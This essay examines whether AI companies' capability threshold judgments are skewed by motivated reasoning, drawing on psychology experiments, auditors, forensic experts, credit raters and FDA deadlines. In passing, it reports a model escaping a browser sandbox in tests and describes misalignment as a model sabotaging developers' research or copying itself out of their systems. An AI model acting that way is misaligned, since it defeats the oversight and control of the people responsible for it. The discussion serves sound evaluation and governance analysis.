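Marcus's point about sandboxing was a fair criticism of the evidence in April, but it is less reassuring now. By September Astra had escaped a browser's sandbox in OpenAI's tests. This doesn't prove that Mythos could have done so, but the missing ability appeared within five months. Aisle's claim isn't very comforting either. If smaller and cheaper models could do much of the same work, Mythos was less special than Anthropic suggested, but the dangerous ability was also more widespread.

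Companies might also exaggerate danger to obtain rules that hurt their rivals. Ingram, in *Anthropic’s new Mythos model*, compares such a company to a boy who cries wolf while selling shares in "Wolf Inc.", though he adds that the wolf eventually comes in the fable. The accusers he discusses include David Sacks, the investor who became the White House's "AI Czar". In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulation that suited it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that the company had supported exempting smaller firms from SB 53, California's AI safety law, which applies only to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million.

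OpenAI faced the same suspicion in August 2026, when it asked California to extend that law to require monitoring of models during development. OpenAI said it wanted to raise safety standards across the industry. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said such rules could become a "moat" protecting established companies if they eventually applied to smaller ones, but he accepted that the protections might be needed anyway (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

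A desire to attract regulation by exaggerating danger can't explain every "above" call. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology in 2025, the same year it lobbied against the California law, warning that small companies would struggle to absorb compliance costs meant for large ones.

Safety staff may also lean toward alarm for reasons unrelated to sales or legislation. Karnofsky says many Anthropic employees move in the same social circles as the wider AI safety community, whose members tend to expect advanced AI to be dangerous. Someone with that expectation may see an ambiguous score as the first sign of the danger she has been predicting. This is motivated reasoning only if she wants the danger to be real, perhaps because she has staked her career on it. Merely expecting it is a different bias with the same result. LeCun's remark about self-delusion would cover both, but he offered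 no evidence about how Anthropic's staff had reached their conclusions.

Biases in opposite directions would cancel out only if they were about equally strong and affected the same calls, and there is reason to doubt that they affect the same calls. A company gains publicity from a frightening ability when it can still sell the model, as OpenAI did with Astra, or offer it to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos. It gains much less from an announcement that obliges it to stop work for years. Companies should therefore be most tempted to exaggerate when an "above" call would do little harm to their business, and most tempted to find a model "below" when an "above" call would do a lot. A company could do both, in which case its loud warnings about one danger would not guarantee that its judgment about another is sound.

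## Does wanting an answer change how people read evidence? Laboratory experiments

Psychologists and economists have run many experiments on whether people who want a particular answer read evidence differently, usually with students or online workers who had little at stake. The usual starting point is *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* by the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990), which distinguishes accuracy goals from directional goals. In her account, people with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, and use the memories, rules and methods they think most appropriate to the problem. People with a directional goal want a particular answer and use the ones most likely to lead to it.

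Kunda also argued that people can't believe whatever they like. They try to build a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion they want only if they succeed. Motivated reasoning feels like ordinary reasoning to them because they don't notice that they have searched only part of what they know, or that they might have justified the opposite conclusion if they had wanted it.

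One experiment she describes shows both the bias and its limit. Researchers led some introverts and extraverts to believe that extraversion was an advantage, and others that introversion was. Both introverts and extraverts rated themselves as more extraverted when extraversion seemed useful, but in either case the extraverts rated themselves as much more extraverted than the introverts did. In a related study, people who had come to see introversion as desirable were quicker to remember times they had behaved like introverts.

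Ambiguity loosens the limit by making a reasonable-sounding justification easier to find. Dunning and colleagues found that people's tendency to rate themselves above average is stronger for traits with several possible meanings, such as sensitivity, than for traits with only one. Each person can define sensitivity as whatever they are good at. When the researchers supplied a specific definition, the tendency shrank. People applying OpenAI's phrase "many hardened real-world critical systems" have a similar choice of meanings.

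Wanting to be right helps people read evidence with less bias. In studies that Kunda reviewed, people relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes when experimenters told them, before they saw the evidence, that they would have to justify their judgments. Telling them afterwards, just before they gave their judgments, made no difference. Time pressure made some of the same biases worse.

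Most people who judge an AI model's capabilities presumably want to be accurate but would also like a particular answer. Sherman and Kunda studied people in roughly that position by having them read a detailed report of a study on whether caffeine sped up or slowed the progress of a serious disease. Participants whose coffee habits made the result unwelcome listed fewer strengths in the study's methods and rated the methods as less sound. They could still tell the stronger parts of the study from the weaker ones, so they had evidently read it carefully. An evaluator who has spent weeks testing a model may likewise know the evidence well and still give too little weight to the part she dislikes.

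### Checking bad news harder

In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), Peter Ditto and David Lopez studied how much evidence people demand before they accept a conclusion. Decision Science News describes the set-up in *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*. Participants put saliva on a test strip that would supposedly show whether they had a dangerous enzyme deficiency, but the strip was ordinary paper that never changed colour. The unchanged strip was bad news for participants who had heard that a change of colour meant they were healthy, and good news for those who had heard that a change meant they had the deficiency.

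Everyone had the same reason to wonder whether the strip needed more time, but people who got bad news waited longer before accepting the result. About half of them tested themselves again, compared with about a fifth of those who got good news. People with bad news also rated the test as less accurate and thought of more unusual recent events that might have affected it.

The same paper reports an experiment in which participants judged a student's intelligence from unflattering information on cards, which they turned over one at a time. Participants who liked the student kept looking for something good to say. According to the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, quoted in Decision Science News, those who disliked him "turned over a few cards, shrugged and called it a day".

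This is selective follow-up, and it supports an assumption behind the earlier example of a team that rechecks only its "above threshold" results. The strip experiment shows that people look harder for reasons to reject bad news, but because rechecking could not change the result, it doesn't measure how often they find invalid ones.

### Learning your side before the evidence

If wishes affect how people take in evidence, it should matter whether they know what they want before they see the evidence. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, tested this with a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Pairs of participants read the same case materials. Each participant predicted what a judge would award and said what settlement would be fair. The two then bargained as plaintiff and defendant, and lost money if they failed to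 agree. The researchers told some pairs their roles before they read the materials and told the others afterwards.

When participants knew their side first, plaintiffs' predictions of the award were on average about $18,500 higher than defendants', and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned it afterwards, the gap was about $7,000 and 6% failed to settle. Participants could earn a bonus for an accurate prediction, so those who skewed their estimates were giving up money. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, concluded from this and related experiments that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively. They also found signs of it in pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

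An adviser, unlike a plaintiff, is supposed to serve someone else, which is closer to the position of a person judging what an AI system can do. In *Bribing the Self* (2020), Uri Gneezy, Silvia Saccardo and colleagues asked participants to recommend one of two investments to a client and gave them a commission for recommending a particular one. Participants who learned about the commission before they evaluated the investments recommended the commissioned one more often than those who learned about it afterwards. The researchers' explanation is that people find it harder to deceive themselves about which investment is better once they have already made up their minds.

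Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023), in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, used a version of this game in which the better recommendation can be calculated. Product A has a 60% chance of paying $2 and otherwise pays nothing. Product B is equally likely to be good, with an 80% chance of paying $2, or bad, with a 40% chance. The adviser sees one random draw from B as a clue to its quality. She earns 15 cents if she recommends the product that carries a commission.

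If the draw pays nothing, the chance that B is bad rises from 50% to 75%. B is then worth $1.00 on average and A is worth $1.20, so an adviser with a commission on B costs her client 20 cents by recommending it. If the draw pays $2, B is worth about $1.33, so an adviser with a commission on A has a conflict of interest.

The researchers randomly assigned 299 advisers to learn about the commission before or after they saw the draw. All of them knew about it when they made their recommendation. The table shows how many recommended the product with the commission.

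| | Learned the commission first | Saw the evidence first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commission and evidence pointed to different products | 79% | 62% |
| Commission and evidence pointed to the same product | 89% | 86% |

Among the 213 advisers who faced a conflict, learning about the commission before seeing the evidence raised the share who gave the advice that paid them by 17 percentage points. With so few advisers, the estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 29 points. Even among those who saw the evidence first, 62% gave the advice that paid them. Many of them presumably knew it was bad advice and were being dishonest. A company that hides its incentives from evaluators until they have read the evidence would therefore not remove the temptation to slant the final decision.

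In an additional test, advisers who saw the commission and the evidence on the same screen behaved like those who had seen the commission first. People got the benefit only if they took in the evidence before they knew which answer would earn the commission.

In further experiments, advisers could choose whether to see their commission or the evidence first. In one group, advisers had to give up a third of their commission to learn about it first, and 41% did. In another, 30% gave up the same amount to see the evidence first. The researchers then followed each adviser's choice only some of the time. Among advisers who got the order they wanted, those who had asked for the commission first gave self-serving advice 19 to 20 percentage points more often when the commission and the evidence conflicted. There was no such gap among those who got the opposite order. The order itself therefore changed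 the advice, so the gap wasn't only due to selfish people asking for the commission first.

It is less clear that motivated reasoning explains all of this. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia paid advisers for accurately estimating the quality of product B. When the evidence conflicted with the commission, the estimates stayed closer to 50%, as if the advisers had partly ignored the evidence. Motivated reasoning predicts this, since advisers who were only lying would have estimated accurately and then given bad advice. But advisers who chose to learn the commission first, and got their choice, also stayed closer to 50% when the evidence suited them, which looks more like ordinary inattention to whatever comes second. The researchers describe their evidence of an extra, self-serving distortion in this group as weak.

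### Moving the criteria

An evaluator can read every score correctly and still reach the answer she wants if she is free to decide what counts as a pass. Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen studied a similar freedom in hiring in *Constructed Criteria* (2005). In one experiment, participants considered either a man or a woman for the job of police chief, and the applicant was either streetwise or well educated. Participants did not see the men and the women as having different strengths, but when the applicant was a man, they tended to decide that the job required whichever qualities he had. They considered education more important when the man was educated than when he was streetwise.

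In another experiment, participants committed to hiring criteria before they learned the applicant's sex, and the discrimination disappeared. This is good evidence that the shifting criteria helped cause the discrimination, because if participants had simply preferred men and looked for an excuse, they could have found a different one.

The experiment was about gender, not money, so its effect size can't be used to estimate the effect on capability judgments. But staff have a similar freedom if they see the results before choosing a pass mark or deciding what a threshold's wording means.

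### When extra scrutiny is reasonable

It can be rational to check unwelcome evidence harder if it is also surprising. On the Bayesian view, a person should combine new evidence with what she already had reason to believe. Suppose an evaluator is 90% confident that a model is below a threshold, and her test gives the right answer 80% of the time for models on either side. If the result is "above", there is a 69% chance that it is wrong. If the result is "below", the chance is only about 3%. She would be right to spend her time rechecking the "above" result, even if she didn't care about the launch.

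Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argue in *Thinking Clearly About Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2020) that the typical experiment can't separate the effect of people's wishes from the effect of their existing beliefs. Researchers give people with opposing politics the same evidence and find that each side accepts what suits it. But the two sides usually start out with different beliefs about the facts as well as different wishes, so what looks like motivated reasoning may be a sensible response to surprising evidence.

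The objection weakens some of the best-known studies. In a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies on whether it deters crime, and they found more faults in the one that contradicted them. They raised legitimate criticisms, such as small samples and missing controls, but applied them selectively. Kunda accepted that prior beliefs might explain this. Prior beliefs might also explain part of the saliva result, since most people don't expect to have a dangerous deficiency.

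She replied with her own experiment, in which people read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, although they presumably had similar beliefs about caffeine. The difference among women appeared only when the article described the risk as serious. Prior beliefs can't easily explain these results, but few of the researchers she reviewed had tried to rule out that explanation in their own studies.

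The experiments on lawsuits and advice avoid most of the problem by assigning people's interests at random. Someone who has just learned that she represents the plaintiff has no new reason to think the plaintiff is right. The advice game has a flaw here, because Saccardo and Serra-Garcia always put the commission on the worse product. But they didn't tell the advisers, who played only once and so couldn't learn the pattern.

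At an AI company, a Bayesian evaluator would check a result harder when it is surprising, and a motivated evaluator would do so when it is unwelcome. While models were weak, an "above" result was both, so nobody could tell the two evaluators apart. As models improve, "below" results should become the surprising ones. If the evaluator in the example were instead 90% confident that a new model was above the threshold, a "below" result would have a 69% chance of being wrong, and she ought to recheck it. A team that still rechecked mainly its "above" results would be hard to defend on Bayesian grounds.

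### How well the results hold up

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the lawsuit experiment in a computer laboratory. Again, fewer pairs settled when they knew their sides before reading the case. But the effect was much smaller than in the original, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured the hypothesis of no effect. The researchers still judged the replication successful. They argued that the smaller effect explained the Bayesian result, and they found that how participants weighed the legal arguments fully accounted for the drop in settlements.

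That verdict seems a little generous. The direction and proposed mechanism match, but the new data are more consistent with no effect than with the original result. The original figures of 28% and 6% would be a poor guide to the size of the bias elsewhere.

The advice game has a better record so far, since *Bribing the Self* and the 2023 experiments both found that the order of information matters, though the two research teams overlapped. An independent laboratory replication is under way, which will include at least 300 people and is due to end in February 2027. Its plan, *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?* (Lai, Wang and Yang, 2026), takes its title from the original. Participants will play many rounds and learn the outcome after each one, and their commission will no longer depend on which product is better. This should show whether the effect survives practice, which matters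 because AI companies judge capabilities repeatedly. The sample is large enough to detect the effect of order, but probably too small to test the findings about which order people prefer.

Small stakes are a weakness of many such experiments. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia multiplied theirs by 10 and by 100 and found no significant change in the effect of order. But those tests involved only 275 and 110 advisers, so they could easily have missed a moderate change. The stakes also remained small, since multiplying a 15-cent commission by 100 raises it only to $15.

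The participants were also rarely experts. One of the experiments recruited 712 people who said they worked in finance or law, and 45% of them chose to learn their commission before seeing the evidence, compared with 55% of the general sample. The difference is modest, and it concerns what they chose to see rather than how well they judged.

Expertise could reduce motivated reasoning or increase it. Kunda found that wanting to be accurate reduces bias only when people know a better way to reason and can call it to mind, which is more often true of experts. But if people need a plausible justification before they can believe what they want, experts can also build one more easily. A specialist who dislikes a test result can think of several real flaws in the test, whereas a novice may have to accept the result. Studies of auditors and other paid professionals are a better guide to which effect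 is stronger.

### What researchers still don't know

According to *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025), after decades of work researchers still do not fully understand what triggers motivated reasoning, which mental processes produce the bias, or how to tell whether a biased judgment came from motivation or from something else.

Uncertainty about the cause matters most for AI companies. Kunda thought that any wish about the outcome, including a wish for money, could bias reasoning. Hutmacher and colleagues discuss a narrower view, that a wish biases reasoning only to the extent that it involves a person's identity. On that view, a coffee drinker resists bad news about coffee because she thinks of herself as a coffee drinker, not simply because she enjoys the taste. They find this view attractive but say it needs more testing, partly because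 similar biases appear in abstract learning tasks unrelated to identity.

If the narrower view is right, a tester's shares in the company may matter less than whether she sees herself as working for the responsible AI company or as someone who warns the world about AI. Two people with the same financial interest could then be biased in opposite directions, and the team's overall bias would depend on who was in it.

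It is also unclear how the wish to be accurate interacts with the wish for a particular answer. Some researchers treat them as opposite ends of one scale, so that more of one means less of the other. Hutmacher and colleagues think it more plausible that a person can feel both strongly at once. If so, a company can't conclude that its evaluators are unbiased just because they care deeply about getting the answer right.

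### What the experiments predict for a capability call

If these findings carry over to AI capability judgments, the bias should be small when the evidence is clear. An evaluator who watches a model take full control of a hardened operating system would find it hard to justify concluding that it can't. The bias should be larger in Karnofsky's grey zone, where the evidence is ambiguous.

Staff at AI companies usually know that the company wants to release a model, and often roughly when, before they see its first score. This also puts them in the less favourable condition of the experiments, like the advisers who learned about their commission first. Review by senior staff might correct this less than one would hope. If testers learn only after reading the results that they will have to defend their reasoning, Kunda's evidence suggests that it is too late to change how they interpret those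 results. Testers who know from the start that a critical team will examine their work should do better. A tight release schedule should make matters worse, even for people with no preference about the outcome, because haste strengthens some of the same errors.

When the criteria are still open, the experiments predict that they will move toward the model's score. For example, they predict that staff who set a pass mark after seeing a result of 0.53 will find good reasons for 0.6 more persuasive than good reasons for 0.5. They also predict that staff will look longer for faults in a test the model has passed than in one it has failed, even when a failure would be more surprising.

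The experiments don't show how large any of these effects would be in AI capability judgments. Such a judgment involves far more money than a laboratory game, which could strengthen the bias, but it also involves weeks of work, several reviewers and the risk of public embarrassment, any of which could weaken it. The 17-point gap in the advice game comes from individuals who spent a few minutes advising a stranger, so it is not a valid estimate for a team of specialists deciding whether a model can help build a weapon.

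## Do paid experts in other professions favour whoever pays them?

Auditors check whether a company's accounts follow accounting rules, and the company usually chooses and pays them. They train for years, their ethical rules require independence, and a scandal can destroy their firm. Arthur Andersen, once one of the largest audit firms, shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. If training, professional norms and real stakes are enough to stop people from favouring whoever pays them, auditors' judgments should not favour their clients.

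### When the rules leave room for judgment

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms. Each read five short cases that the accounting rules did not clearly settle, such as when to record revenue. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that they worked for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. The effect was no different for older or more experienced auditors.

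The published statistics are compatible with a true difference between the groups of under 1 percentage point to about 15. The cases were hypothetical, so some auditors may have just acted out their assigned role. But the experiment could also understate the bias in real audits, where auditors have fees to lose and may have known the client for years. The participants had also just signed a consent form entitled "Auditor independence and bias", which probably put them on guard. Because the cases had no agreed answer, the experiment can't show which group was closer to the truth.

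Hackenbrack and Nelson (1996), in *Auditors' Incentives and Their Application of Financial Accounting Standards*, studied experienced auditors deciding whether to let a client use an aggressive reporting method when they had an incentive to allow it. The auditors justified aggressive reporting by the way they interpreted the accounting standards. These justifications don't reveal what the auditors believed, because an auditor who had knowingly decided to please her client would also need a convenient interpretation.

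Forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, who assess offenders for courts, have more exact tools. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 of them to score offenders on two standard risk scales. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes how the researchers trained the experts, then introduced them to a lawyer who said he was working on a large case. He talked to them for about 15 minutes, telling half that he was with the prosecution and half that he was with the defence. All the experts then scored the same three main files.

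On the Psychopathy Checklist, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. In research settings, two experts scoring the same person on this scale come within two points of each other 92% of the time. Across all possible pairings of a prosecution expert with a defence expert, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29% of cases, which ordinary error should produce less than 3% of the time. The bias was smaller on the other scale, the Static-99, which leaves less to the scorer's judgment. The experts' experience, specialty and attitudes toward sex offenders did not explain the differences.

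Researchers had already found that experts' scores in real trials favoured the side that hired them, but lawyers might hire experts who already lean their way. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that such field studies can't explain why experts are partial. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, note that random assignment rules out the lawyers' choice as the cause. But it doesn't isolate the effect of payment. Both sides paid the same fee, and the lawyer gave each group a different pep talk, which may have persuaded some experts. There was also no neutral group, so we can't tell whether one side's experts were more biased than the other's.

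Later experiments have had mixed results. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) describes one team's failed attempt to create this bias with letters from opposing parties. In Otzipka and Volbert's own experiment, 159 psychologists and psychology students assessed an allegation of child sexual abuse for the defence, the accessory prosecution or the court. Their ratings of the statement's credibility did not differ significantly between these groups. But those working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence that undermined the statement than those working for the accessory prosecution, and a structured method for comparing hypotheses didn't significantly reduce this. Only ten participants were certified specialists in legal psychology, so the experiment is weaker evidence about experienced experts than the American one.

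### When the client can go elsewhere

In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. About half stayed under the existing system, and independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements. The auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for soot and other airborne particles, while the engineers found that 59% did.

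The researchers made four changes for the other factories:

- They assigned auditors at random, so a factory could not choose a lenient one.
- They paid auditors a flat fee from a central fund.
- They had engineers recheck 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, they paid accurate auditors more.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new rules. The factories responded by polluting less.

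The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They found some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped, but they did not vary it at random. The case is also weak evidence about sincere bias. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would typically have cost about 40,000 to carry out properly, so many auditors were probably inventing readings rather than misinterpreting them.

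Credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis are a closer match to AI companies, because they combined a formal test with a committee's judgment. They rated collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), investments that pool loans or bonds and divide the income into slices. The top slice is the safest because its investors are paid first. The banks that assembled CDOs usually needed an AAA rating, the highest available, for that slice. They could run the agencies' software themselves before asking for a rating, and if they disliked an agency's answer, they could pay a small fee and try another.

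Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared the ratings one agency gave 916 CDOs with the results of the agency's own model. A 2009 version of the paper reports that the model would have rated 63.4% of the average CDO as AAA, but the agency gave that rating to 75.5%. For a $100 million CDO, this added about $12 million to the supposedly safest slice. The agency did not document these adjustments, and 84% of them were upward.

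The agency made the largest upward adjustments to the CDOs that did worst in the model. In the lowest-scoring fifth, the model supported an AAA slice of 42.6%, and the agency raised it to 69.4%. In the highest-scoring fifth, the average adjustment was close to zero. The agency later downgraded the CDOs with larger adjustments more severely than the others. If the committee had been correctly adjusting for a model that underrated some CDOs, those CDOs should have performed at least as well as the rest.

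The agency also seems to have applied a looser standard than the one it published. Until April 2007, 91.2% of the CDOs it rated AAA met only its own standard for AA, the next category down. It tightened the standard for new CDOs that month but left earlier ones on the looser standard, and Griffin and Tang could find no announcement of the change.

The main weakness is that Griffin and Tang could not observe everything the committee knew. The agencies said they also considered the manager's experience, insurance and access to emergency funds. These explained almost none of the adjustments, but some unmeasured factor might. The study also did not include a similar group of raters with no reason to please the banks. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Strobl and Xia on two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The difference between their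 ratings was larger where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

Competition also seems to have influenced ratings. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang found in *Rating Shopping or Catering?* that agencies adjusted ratings upward when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. Anthropic's old escape clause, which also depended on what competitors did, created a similar incentive.

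### Did they believe what they reported?

All of these people said or signed something that suited whoever paid them, but they may have believed it or been dishonest. The best way to tell which is to ask people for a private judgment and pay them for accuracy. Moore and colleagues did this in another experiment, but with 112 members of the public rather than auditors. Some acted as agents for the buyer or seller of a fictional company. They then privately estimated its value and earned $3 if they came within $3 million of a panel of professors' estimate of $14 million.

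Sellers' agents gave an average estimate of $17.6 million, and buyers' agents $9.8 million. When the researchers asked the agents how much their role had shifted their estimates, the shifts reported by the two groups explained only about $1 million of the $7.8 million gap. Agents paid a fixed fee were also biased, and the researchers found no significant effect from tying pay to the sale price. The researchers concluded that working for one side mattered more than money.

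No study in this group asked working professionals for private judgments in the same way, though the study of forensic experts comes closest. When Murrie and Boccaccini later sent the experts their scores, the experts still tended to think other people were the ones vulnerable to bias. Those in the public sector suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones. This is consistent with sincere bias, but an expert who had knowingly slanted a score would also have had reason to say it.

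There is less evidence about what the credit raters believed. One analyst complained in an email that her firm's model missed half of a deal's risk, adding that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it". But the US securities regulator examined more than two million emails and found only a few like this. Most raters may have believed in their ratings, or they may have avoided putting their doubts in writing.

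| Who was judging | What shifted | Evidence of sincere belief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members of the public, in Moore and colleagues | Private estimates of a company's value | Strong, because accuracy paid and the gap remained |
| Forensic experts, in Murrie and colleagues | Risk scores for the same offenders | Moderate, because they did not recognise their own bias |
| Auditors, in Moore and colleagues | Approval of a company's accounts | Weak, because they may have been playing a part |
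| Credit raters, in Griffin and Tang | Size of the AAA slice | Weak, because the data cover ratings, not beliefs |
| Pollution auditors, in Duflo and colleagues | Reported emissions | None, because many probably invented readings |

The strongest evidence of sincere bias therefore comes from people without professional training, while the largest distortions with real money at stake may have been partly or wholly dishonest. This makes it hard to accept the conclusion of *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein, 1997) that impartial auditing is psychologically impossible under existing arrangements. An effect of 8 percentage points in a questionnaire is also too small to support so strong a claim. The results from Gujarat show that different arrangements can make reports much more truthful, but not whether they would also correct sincere mistakes.

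### Approvals before a deadline

A release date puts pressure on evaluators even if nobody pays them for a particular answer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also works to deadlines. Drug companies pay fees that help fund its reviews, and in return it aims to decide on applications by set dates.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with other drugs approved since 1993. MM+M, a trade magazine, reported that 14% of the 97 drugs approved just before a deadline later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of 216 others. That is about 14 drugs against six or seven, so moving a few between groups could change the result considerably. FDA staff disputed the study in the journal that published it, citing errors in the data. Using a richer dataset, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found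 that approvals piled up before deadlines and that those drugs had more safety problems.

Drugs approved close to a deadline might have more safety problems because reviewers rush, or because difficult applications take longer, which makes riskier drugs more likely to reach the deadline anyway. Internal deadlines, such as the end of a month, offer a better test because they have nothing to do with how safe a drug is. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) found in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* that approvals surge at the end of each month, before major holidays and in December. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.64% of approvals came in December, more than twice the 8.3% that an even spread would give.

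NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020), a summary of the same research, links drugs approved in these surges to more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths. This is harder to explain by difficult applications alone. But officials may choose which files to finish before a holiday, and if they choose the doubtful ones, the timing would not be the cause of the harm.

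Neither line of research shows motivated reasoning, because tired or hurried reviewers can miss a danger without wanting to. The method also reveals only wrongful approvals, since a drug that the FDA wrongly rejects never reaches the patients it might have helped.

The FDA can meet its deadline by rejecting a drug, but an AI company can meet a launch date only if its capability judgment allows a launch. The company is therefore under pressure to reach a particular answer, as well as a quick one. That pressure is weaker when the safeguards are ready, as they were when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra soon after its Critical rating.

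### How close is the comparison with AI developers?

Staff at an AI company judge their own employer's product, which should make bias more likely. The forensic experts' scores shifted after about 15 minutes with a lawyer they had just met, whereas a tester may have spent years at the company and have friends who built the model. Her bias is not necessarily many times larger, though. In a third experiment by Moore and colleagues, letting agents get to know their clients for a few minutes did not significantly increase the bias. But belonging to one side was enough to cause some bias, even when agents had nothing to gain from it.

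Many employees also hold shares. The laboratory finding that pay had no effect offers little reassurance here, because the stakes were so small. Agents whose pay depended on the price earned 50 cents for each $1 million it moved in their client's favour, so the gap between the two sides' private estimates was worth less than $4 to them. Employees can have far more at stake. A hypothetical employee with $1 million in shares would lose $10,000 if a delay cut the company's value by 1%. The evidence from rating agencies suggests that large sums do matter, though there the money went mainly to the firm rather than to the person making the judgment.

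Some teams within a company can be under less pressure to make the sale than others. Duflo and colleagues cite another study by Griffin and Tang, which found that the team monitoring existing CDOs at one rating agency judged them more accurately than the more business-minded team that gave the initial ratings. This suggests that the people who run the tests at an AI company may face very different pressure from those responsible for the launch. But OpenAI's leadership chooses who reviews the test report, which gives the company some of the power that Gujarat's factories had when they chose their own auditors.

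The lack of a settled standard is probably the most important difference. Forensic experts were more biased on the scale that left more to their judgment. Otzipka and Volbert cite work by McAuliff and Arter in which expert witnesses took sides mainly when the evidence was ambiguous. A capability threshold leaves more to judgment than either risk scale. Developers, like the rating committees, make the final decision by weighing the evidence as a whole.

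Outsiders could compare a rating agency's final rating with the rating its model produced. US rules now require agencies to record why the two differ when the difference is material, as the SEC, the securities regulator, noted in a case involving Standard & Poor's. An AI company has no single model that produces a provisional verdict on a system's capabilities, so outsiders can't measure how far staff departed from such a verdict, and a bias of the same size would be harder to find.

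Bias is also more likely when experts rarely learn whether they were right, a problem AI testers share with some other professions. A forensic expert may never find out whether a score was correct, and someone who judges that a model can't help build a biological weapon may never find out either. Credit raters did eventually learn how wrong they had been, as only 36.9% of the AAA ratings in Griffin and Tang's data were still AAA by July 2009.

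Other differences favour the AI companies. A Gujarat auditor could invent a reading because the regulator barely looked at the reports. System cards have many critical readers, so inventing scores would be much riskier, which makes Gujarat a poor guide to what AI companies do. Critical readers offer less protection against a sincere misinterpretation, which colleagues may share.

Many staff at AI companies also joined because they fear the technology. None of the professionals in these studies had chosen their job mainly to prevent the harm they were judging, so the studies can't show how much this motive protects against bias. The forensic experts' attitudes toward sex offenders did not explain their scores, which suggests that a strong opinion about a danger may not outweigh an employer's influence, though choosing a career to prevent that danger is a stronger commitment than holding an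 opinion about it. A tester who took the job to prevent a catastrophe has a reason to recheck a reassuring result, and colleagues who share her fear are likely to object if she doesn't. This is probably the best reason to expect less bias at an AI company than at a rating agency, at least while such people have a real say in the judgment.

Even a bias as large as the auditors' would be hard for outsiders to detect. Suppose a developer made ten borderline calls in a year, and its interests raised the chance of judging a model "below" the threshold by 8 percentage points each time. On average, fewer than one of the ten calls would change, and outsiders couldn't tell which one from the published results.

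## How two disputed calls were made: GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a model after making a judgment about it that outsiders disputed. OpenAI decided that GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, did not need safeguards that OpenAI's safety framework appeared to require. Anthropic decided, mainly on the basis of a survey of its own staff, that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace a junior researcher. More is public than usual about how the two companies reached these decisions.

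### The safeguards OpenAI did not apply

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. It passed all three of OpenAI's early-warning tests, whereas earlier models had failed at least one. Its clearest gain was in simulated attacks on computer networks, where it completed 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it couldn't be certain the model had reached the High level, but would treat it as High because it couldn't rule that out.

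Under OpenAI's framework, a model at that level needs tighter security and protections against misuse by outsiders. When OpenAI uses the model on a large scale internally, the framework also requires protections against misalignment, the danger that the model will work against its developers, for example by sabotaging their research or copying itself out of their systems.

OpenAI put the misuse protections in place, but its protections against misalignment were incomplete. It had monitored how its models behaved when staff used them for five months, but not in real time. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not prevent harm well enough for a Safeguards Report, in which it has to show that its protections are sufficient.

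The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore California law. Nolan (2026) explained in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that SB 53 had required large developers since January to follow the frameworks they publish. The law also forbids misleading statements about whether they have done so. Gallagher puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied, and the state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

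### Two readings of the same table

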